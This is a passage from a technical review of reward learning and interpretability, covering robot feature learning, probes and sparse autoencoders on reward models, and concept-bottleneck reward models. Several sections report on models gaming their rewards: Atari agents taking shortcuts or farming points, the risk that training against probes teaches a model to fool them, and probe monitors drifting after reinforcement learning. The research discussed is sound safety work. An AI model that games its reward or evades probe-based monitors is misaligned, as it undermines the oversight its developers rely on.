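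A study with ten people produced smaller gains. It used only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, which the researchers explained to the participants in advance. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and a single encoder learned from all 1,000 answers. Its error in recovering the features was half that of a random network. Rewards built on it also predicted people's preferences better (F(1, 18) = 6.02, p = 0.025), even for people whose similarity answers were not in the training data (F(1, 18) = 4.75, p = 0.043).

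In these experiments, better recovery of the features accompanied better rewards, as the case for matching them predicts. But the held-out comparisons came from the same collections of paths as the training comparisons, so they could not expose a rule that works only in those scenes. Some participants also found it hard to weigh height against distance when judging similarity, so their answers may have partly reflected their preferences, although the method is supposed to learn features that suit any preference.

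### The person's simplified picture of the task

A robot that has all the right features can still misread a person who is missing one. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use the term "construal" for the simplified picture a person plans with. A pedestrian who doesn't know about bike lanes may stop in one. An observer who assumes the pedestrian does know about them could conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

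Standard IRL looks for the reward R that best explains an observed path ζ, assuming that the person plans with the true rules T of how actions lead to outcomes. Rane and colleagues infer the rules in the person's head, T̃, along with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In the main example, Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. Standard IRL infers that she prefers fast food.

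Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the construal. The bound is the product of the largest reward, γ/(1 − γ)², and the largest difference between T and T̃, where γ is the discount applied to rewards at each further step. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. The bound allows for a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs. If Alice mistakes an open door for a locked one, the difference between T and T̃ takes its maximum value of 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

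The researchers therefore tested the idea in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. The mazes contained blocks with notches that served as shortcuts, which some simulated walkers did not notice. Four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and awareness of the notches, each walked through three mazes. The walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches could reach the pink goal in only one maze, and standard IRL wrongly but confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint model inferred the correct preference, and it did about as well as standard IRL when the walkers knew about the notches.

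When 100 people saw the same paths, 70% correctly inferred this walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with standard IRL's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also mentioned that walkers might overlook the notches, so the study shows only that people can take construals into account when given a hint.

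The joint model's task was also easy, since the researchers had specified the possible construals in advance. Outside a maze, a person might have overlooked countless things. The example also shows that the best representation for interpreting behaviour may not be the best one for acting. A robot needs Alice's mistaken map to work out that she likes the bakery, but it should use the correct map to fetch her coffee.

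### What the robot cannot know to ask

Teaching features one by one takes effort. At ten traces each, the eight candidate features in *Asking Smarter Questions* would require 80 traces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that traces are purely supplementary feedback, so people still have to teach the reward separately. Some features may also be too abstract to demonstrate. A person can easily lead a gripper away from a laptop, but it is less clear how they would demonstrate comfort.

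A bigger problem is that someone has to realize that a feature is missing. In the FERL study, the researchers told participants what to teach. The robot's confidence test is meant to find gaps, but Bobu and Peng describe several ways it can go wrong. A clumsy push or a badly learned feature can look like evidence of a missing feature. Worse, the existing features may explain the person's input even when the relevant one is absent. This happened at the old table, where edge closeness accounted for every choice. The robot's confidence would have stayed high, and it would have had no reason to ask about the laptop.

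More recent work makes better use of people's time when the robot does have the right features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature φᵢ and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. The probability depends only on the product of θᵢ and βᵢ, so demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, uses a language model to judge which of them are likely to matter, and asks the person for new demonstrations that they give while paying attention to those features. In simulation and with people teaching a real arm, these requests led to more accurate rewards than random requests did.

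*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which are less work. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and learns the rest from scratch. It then picks the pairs of paths that should be most informative to compare, and tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, starting from these assumptions improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

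Both methods choose their questions from the robot's existing list of candidate features. If the list includes closeness to the table's edge but not closeness to the laptop, the robot can ask about every listed feature and still carry the coffee over the laptop.

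## The case for reading named attributes from a reward model

A robot with a list of candidate features can ask people about each one. A reward model for text has only a vector with thousands of unnamed entries. Some researchers therefore choose an attribute that people care about, such as an answer's honesty, safety, correctness or length, and test whether they can predict it from the vector.

Reading named attributes shows which ones a representation encodes and which it lacks, while a single similarity score does not. The method also works on finished reward models, which often mishandle these attributes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models. Their accuracy at picking correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question a model could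 otherwise get right, the model preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

### From labelled answers to a probe

To build a probe for uncertainty, Fein and colleagues wrote two versions of each answer. One began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They ran many such pairs through the reward model with its weights frozen and recorded the vector that the reward head receives.

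The simplest probe is the difference between the average vector of the hedged answers, h̄₊, and that of the direct answers, h̄₋, rescaled to length 1:

p = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖.

The reading for a new answer with vector h is the dot product p · h. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) for hedged answers and (1, 1) for direct ones. Then p is (1, 0), and a natural cutoff is 2, halfway between the readings of the two averages. An answer with the vector (2.7, 4) has a reading of 2.7 and counts as hedged.

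Logistic regression is a common alternative. It fits weights w and a constant b so that

P(attribute present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

matches the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, a linear probe can often fit any labels at all, so researchers judge it on examples it has not seen. Besides accuracy, they often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher reading than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

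Linear probes suit reward models because the reward head is usually linear too. If no linear probe can recover an attribute from the vector the head receives, even with plenty of data, no linear head on that vector can make the score follow the attribute. A well-run probe that fails is therefore a warning that the reward may generalize poorly unless the developers retrain the encoder, while a successful probe shows only that a suitable head could exist.

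### Controls

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. The paper defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

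A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

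This control is hard to apply to attributes of whole answers because, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, whole answers rarely repeat as words do. Newer work adapts the control to the most likely shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning let a model recover the right answer. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For a reward model, a researcher could similarly shuffle correctness labels among answers of equal length.

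A probe should also be compared with simple baselines. Belinkov's list includes always guessing the most common label and probing a copy of the model with random weights. Another baseline uses only the words of the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) probes reasoning models for undue agreement with the user. Its activation probe beat the text baseline by 15.2 percentage points on one model but lost to it by 8.7 points on another. On the second model, the researchers learned nothing from the activations that they could not have learned more easily from the words.

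Only a test on new scenes, not any of these controls, would expose the robot that confuses the laptop with the edge of the table. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes such a test, with probes trained on seven types of scenario and tested on an eighth. Fein and colleagues built their length probe from answers to school maths problems, and it still detected length in a much broader set of prompts.

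A probe that fails such a test may have missed information that the representation contains. The robot with both features encodes laptop closeness, but a probe trained at the old table could not have learned which of the two features to read. Retraining the probe on the new scenes would show whether the information is there.

Even a probe that transfers well may detect something other than the attribute it is named after. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that, at some layers of a language model, a direction meant to capture sycophancy separated agreement from disagreement, but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar finding by Beigi and colleagues in a reward model, where a detector trained on answers that exploit a bias towards length also detected answers that exploit sycophancy, and vice versa. A developer should therefore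 check what else a probe for honesty detects before relying on it.

### Finding attributes without labels

Probes share a weakness with the robot's questions, since somebody has to think of an attribute before anyone can label it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this by learning a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. In one common version, it rewrites a vector x in two steps:

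z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The first step computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary and sets all but the K strongest to zero. The second step reconstructs the vector by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the original vector x and its reconstruction x̂. Because each vector must be reconstructed from only a few features, the dictionary tends to represent patterns that recur across many texts.

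The features are numbered and have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a person or a language model describe what the texts have in common. Since a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, researchers usually narrow the search first. *SteerRM* (2026) looks for formatting features in reward models by comparing answers that differ only in format or style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses labels to train particular dictionary features to represent length, sycophancy and confidence, and leaves the rest unconstrained.

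### Safety features in a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for safety features in reward models they had built on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The training data were about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. Their SAE had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at once. They trained it first on general text and then on the preference data, using only the last token of each sentence in the second stage.

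Shi and colleagues ranked the features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. If h₊ and h₋ are a feature's total strengths over the two sets, its contrast is

s = (h₊ − h₋) / (h₊ + h₋ + C),

where C is the average of h₊ + h₋ over all features. With C = 50, totals of 80 and 20 give a contrast of 0.40, while totals of 4 and 1 give only 0.05, so rarely active features rank low. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. They were looking at the same example texts, however, so their agreement doesn't show that a description holds for other texts.

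The top-ranked feature shows how hard it can be to name features. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature was much more active in the preferred answers (a contrast of +0.59), where such content should be rare. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals.

To test whether the features as a group track safety, Shi and colleagues used them to choose which training data to corrupt. They measured how strongly each answer activated the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, and scored each pair of answers by how far the preferred answer exceeded the rejected one on this measure. Then they swapped the preferred and rejected labels in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they also swapped labels in random pairs and in pairs chosen by the difference between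 the two answers' rewards. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Labels swapped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, by reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

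Swapping the labels of pairs chosen by their safety features reduced safety accuracy the most and did not reduce chat accuracy. With just 0.5% of labels swapped, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1%. The features clearly pick out pairs that teach a reward model about safety.

Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Swapping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, presumably by chance, so gains of under two points are weak evidence. The two experiments show that the features carry information about safety, which an ordinary text classifier might also have provided, but neither experiment changes a feature inside a reward model.

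### Scoring answers from a few directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to build a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. They measured how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected answers, and kept the 128 features that most favoured each side. A small neural network then computed the score from the dot products of an answer's vector with these 256 feature directions. The method used less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the reward models they compared it with, and about 1,000 training examples per dataset.

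The researchers varied the small network's input, using Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Two of the three datasets concern safety, and the third concerns truthfulness.

| Input to the network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones in accuracy. Information about which answer people prefer is evidently so widespread in the vector that almost any 256 directions will pick up most of it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the selected directions correspond to particular human concepts.

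Liu and colleagues also used the rewards to filter a language model's own answers, which differed from the reward's training data, and then trained the model on the answers that remained. The selected directions led to better results than the whole vector on all three datasets, although the whole vector had been at least as accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. This would be expected if the selected features were more stable on new data, but the advantage was only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

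### Probe readings as the reward

If a probe can read correctness from activations, its output could serve as a reward. There is some evidence that language models encode the correctness of their own answers. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be right. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, and less than 1% of the hidden state's entries were enough for the prediction.

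Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used such readings to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, first used web search to check about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the probability that each was false. When that probability reached 0.7, Gemma had to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Two more probes estimated whether a correction or retraction had resolved the error, and their readings provided the reward. All four probes can combine information from many tokens, so they are more flexible than linear probes.

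The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. It drew 32 candidate corrections or retractions for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and 13 from resolving errors. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model made about 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the reduction did not require training on the reward. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer when nothing was inserted, so training did not make it avoid claims. Computing the rewards cost about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini would have.

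Optimizing a probe's reading can teach a model to write text that fools the probe. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training, so the model being trained could influence the reward only through its text, not its activations. Gemini's grades suggest that the improvement was real. Gemma properly corrected or retracted about 17% of the false claims that the probes had flagged before training, and more than half by step 264 of 360. At the end of training, the reward probes also chose among candidates equally well using either the original model's activations or the trained model's.

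The probe that flags false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but in use it missed about four in ten of them. Training was not the main cause, because the researchers' counts imply that the probe caught only 62% of false claims even on the model it came from, before training. It caught 61% afterwards, or 56% when the system inserted corrections.

The reward also failed to generalize to correct claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Its designers had trained the correction and retraction probes only on false claims, and the model earned nothing for maintaining a claim. Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of the wrongly flagged claims before training and almost none afterwards. The damage was small because there was only about one such claim per answer. Prasad and colleagues also accept that longer optimization might still teach the model to evade the probes.

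*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines how a probe performs after reinforcement learning changes the activations it reads. The probe was trained to detect whether a problem's answer was derivable, and it was 99% accurate on one base model. In ten later training runs that collapsed, the average reading for underivable problems drifted above the old cutoff, so the probe would typically have classed them as derivable. Their readings were still usually lower than those for derivable problems, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. A reward that only has to rank answers might still work after such a drift, but a monitor with a fixed cutoff would not.

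### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that passes the controls shows that a representation contains information about an attribute that a simple function can extract, for the kinds of input tested. Belinkov stresses that this does not show that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

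A reward model may encode correctness and still score answers only by their length, just as the robot with both features may still score paths by the edge of the table. To find out whether a real reward model does this, researchers have to change how the model represents the attribute and see whether the score changes. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small language model. Removing features that supported a probe's toxicity reading more than halved the reading but didn't change the model's next word.

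## The case for building rewards out of named concepts

A probe may detect an attribute that has no effect on the reward. Some researchers avoid this problem by building reward models that first estimate named concepts, such as how correct, safe and readable an answer is, and then compute the reward from those estimates alone. Developers can see which concepts contributed to an answer's reward. If the model has misjudged the answer's safety, they can replace that estimate and recompute the reward.

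### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. A function g turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and a function f turns those scores into the output, so the model computes f(g(x)). The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the output. One model grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another identifies 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

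Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns separately from the true labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

loss on the output + λ · loss on the concepts.

A large λ keeps the scores close to the concept labels. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose bottleneck scores need not match the labels.

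| Training | X-ray grade (typical error, scale 0 to 3) | Bird species (% wrong) | Birds on new backgrounds (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 62.7 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but reduced it by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on birds. The concepts could also be read more accurately from the bottleneck, which got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

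The last column comes from a test of generalization. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models made fewer errors than the ordinary network. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so g was trained on black wings against many backgrounds, which made it less likely to rely on any one of them. Even so, the bottleneck models misidentified about half the birds, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

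They also simulated an expert who corrects the model's concepts. On X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with radiologists' values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model improved the most when all ten were replaced, because its f had learned from true values. A jointly trained model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse with corrections because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. This problem is related to concept leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it names.

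### Mixing concept scores into a reward

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to reward models for text. Its model, ArmoRM, learns from ratings instead of comparisons. A comparison discards the size of the difference between two answers, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 3 against a 2. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

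The importance of each rating depends on the request. Safety should count for much more when somebody asks about explosives than when they need help with algebra. A small network called a gate therefore uses only the prompt to compute 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the ratings, so the answer can affect it only through its 19 ratings.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so any such mixture would have favoured wordy answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, chosen so that the adjusted rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. The adjusted ratings could still correlate with verbosity on other kinds of answers.

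ArmoRM took little compute to build because Wang and colleagues started from a finished reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and froze its encoder. They fitted the 19 ratings by linear regression on a CPU, using about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets, and trained the gate on a single GPU with about a million comparisons. The 19 scores are therefore linear probes on an existing representation, except that the reward depends on their outputs.

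ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. The named ratings may not account for the whole gain, because adding the new layers also involved further training on ratings and comparisons.

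The names are also imprecise, because a score called "honesty" measures what its annotators, or its language model, took honesty to be. ArmoRM has two separate scores for helpfulness, one learned from 200 human annotators and the other from GPT-4, because the two sets of ratings followed different instructions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found a similar problem with concepts defined through example texts, where two language models given identical prompts for such texts produced different directions for the same concept.

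### Ten concepts and a worked reward

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticize ArmoRM for repeating concepts, for drawing its labels unevenly from different datasets, and for never testing whether the concept scores are accurate. Their own Concept Bottleneck Reward Model (CB-RM) has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward of answer y to prompt x is

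r(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y),

where cₖ is the answer's score on concept k, and wₖ is the weight that a small network gives the concept for this prompt. Weights can be negative.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together. Answer A is correct but clumsy, and answer B is long, pleasant to read and partly wrong. In this example, the six concepts not shown have a weight of zero.

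| Concept | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.75 |
| Safety | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.50 |
| Readability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Verbosity | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.14 |

A's reward is 2.26 and B's is 1.07. The difference is 1.19, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 77% probability that a person prefers A. If a pharmacist notices that A's correctness score is too high and lowers it to 0.2, A's lead shrinks to 0.29 and the probability falls to 57%.

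A request for a bedtime story might instead produce weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.3. Two stories with the same concept scores as A and B would then have rewards of 1.19 and 1.70, and the model would rank the second higher.

### Choosing which concept labels to buy

CB-RM learns its concepts from labels that record which of two answers is better on a given concept. Laguna and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 prompts with four answers each. Labelling even one pair of answers per prompt on all ten concepts would take about 640,000 labels, so their method requests 320 at a time and tries to pick the most useful ones.

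It ranks the possible labels by expected information gain. Let p be the predicted probability that the first answer is better on a concept. Different plausible settings of the model's parameters give different values of p, and the gain is

H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.) If one setting gives p = 0.9 and another gives p = 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction by itself has an entropy of 0.47. The label is worth 0.53 bits, because it will show which setting is better. If both settings give p = 0.5, the label is worth nothing. The model is just as uncertain as before, but its possible versions agree, and the answers may simply be equally good.

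In five runs with different random seeds, this rule raised the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference. Accuracy on preferences was about the same for every rule, so the extra labels improved the accuracy of the concept scores but not of the reward.

The experiment cannot show whether ten concepts are enough to capture what people prefer. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, supplied the concept labels. Laguna and colleagues then calculated the preference labels as a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so nothing outside the list could affect which answer counted as better.

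These results, which used vectors from Llama 2, also depended on the encoder. With vectors from Llama 3, the concepts were already easy to read, and collecting more labels brought little or no improvement. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on UltraFeedback, although a stronger model might also encode such concepts better without that training.

### Naming the concepts afterwards

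Concept labels cost money, and somebody has to decide which concepts to label. The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM), which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, requires neither the labels nor that decision. It uses a language model only up to its middle layer and passes the last token's vector from that layer through a sparse autoencoder. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features' strengths, with learned weights. In the version based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

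Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE on about a billion tokens of general text and the reward on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. Each stage took 40 GPU-hours, the first on consumer graphics cards and the second on data-centre ones. GPT-4o described the features only after both stages, based on the texts that activated them.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for Skywork-Reward, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama. Evidently, computing the reward from a sparse set of features does not have to make it less accurate. But SARM still scored 68.4, above ArmoRM, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a randomly initialized layer of the same size. Like the result with SparseRM's random directions, this shows that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the features correspond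 to human concepts.

The weights give developers some control over the rewards. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while those for other answers hardly changed.

SARM's design ensures that the reward comes from its features, but the names given to those features are less dependable. GPT-4o linked one feature to ethical considerations, but a polite closing line that offers further help also activates it, so a developer who raises the weight on "ethics" may also be rewarding politeness. Another feature supposedly detects derogatory and offensive text, yet one of its examples is a mild joke about three men in a bar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

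### Actions from named concepts

Researchers have also put concept bottlenecks into policies, the part of a system that chooses actions. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which play Atari video games. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, and computes relations between them, such as distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree a person can follow.

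SCoBots did at least as well as conventional deep networks on all nine games tested, but they had considerable help. The list of objects came from the console's memory and was almost free of errors. The researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. Without this guidance, SCoBots did worse than random play in Skiing.

The decision trees exposed a shortcut in Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. One tree largely ignored the ball and moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so their heights had a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play. The deep network's score also fell to that level, even though heat maps of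 the inputs that influenced it had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

This is the table-edge problem again. The bottleneck did not prevent it, because the opponent's position was on the list of concepts the agent could use. But the bottleneck made the shortcut visible to anyone who read the tree, and easy to remove. After Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list and retrained the agent, it could play both versions of the game.

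Named concepts can also be used to repair a reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there. With an extra reward based on the distance between mother and joey, SCoBots completed the level.

With several agents, the concepts can include each agent's estimates about the others. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained pairs of agents to cook soup together in a simulated kitchen, then overwrote all of each agent's estimates about its teammate. This made reward collapse for a pair in which one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes, but reward did not fall for a pair that had worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself can also reveal whether it is a lazy teammate, because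 the team does just as well without a lazy agent's contribution.

### What the list leaves out

A short list of concepts will almost certainly miss something that people value. For example, an answer can be correct, safe and readable but tactless, and a reward with no concept for tact can penalize the tactlessness only by accident. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a set of concepts incomplete if it cannot fully explain the output, and treats incomplete sets as the realistic case.

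Whether a list looks complete depends on the data. At the old table, a list with tilt and closeness to the edge but no laptop would have looked complete. ArmoRM partly avoids the problem by including ratings of overall quality among its 19 scores. Such a rating can cover tact and anything else the raters noticed, but a developer can learn little from it about why an answer did well.

Leaving out concepts can greatly reduce performance. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The robots based their actions on five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was in range, the opponents' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' orientation and position. With two robots on each side, the defenders won 83% of games using all five kinds, but only 23%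 without orientation and position.

The usual remedy is to add unnamed channels alongside the concepts so that the model can learn what the concepts leave out. In the game of tag, an unnamed channel with 23 numbers raised the win rate from 23% to 51%, although results differed widely between the two training runs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows such channels supplying information that the concepts lacked in an image classifier. The channels varied a lot for clothing the concepts could not tell apart, such as shirts and T-shirts, and stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts fully identified.

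But adding an unnamed channel makes corrections less reliable. Suppose the coffee robot's reward should fall by 4 when the cup tips onto its side. Training might give the tilt concept a weight of −1 and let the unnamed channel, which also encodes tilt, account for the other −3. The rewards are right as long as both detect the tilt. But if both miss it, a person who corrects the tilt score from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by only 1. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a channel would prevent clean corrections. To keep the named and unnamed parts separate, Zabounidis and colleagues removed some of the correlation between them during training, but not all of it, because stronger separation made training less stable.

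They also tried corrections on real robots, which move differently from simulated ones. With all five concepts and no unnamed channel, the defenders won 25% of 20 games without corrections and 95% when a program corrected every mistaken concept. The model with the unnamed channel won 10% without corrections and none with them. The channel may not be the cause, however, because that model had no orientation or position scores that could be corrected, and the other model won only 20% when the program corrected every concept except those two.

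*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) offers a clearer comparison by testing bird classifiers that can carry extra information past their concepts. Several of them stopped benefiting from corrections when the list of attributes was incomplete, which is when the extra information is needed. They benefited again with all 112 attributes, though less than independently trained bottlenecks did.

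Some methods reduce this drawback. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* randomly switches off parts of the unnamed channel during training, so the channel learns more slowly and the model relies more on the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) updates the unnamed channels whenever someone corrects a concept. For example, if a channel and a concept have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, raising the concept by 0.5 raises the channel's expected value by 0.4. The update helps only if the correlation still holds in the new situation, unlike the one between the laptop and the edge of the table.

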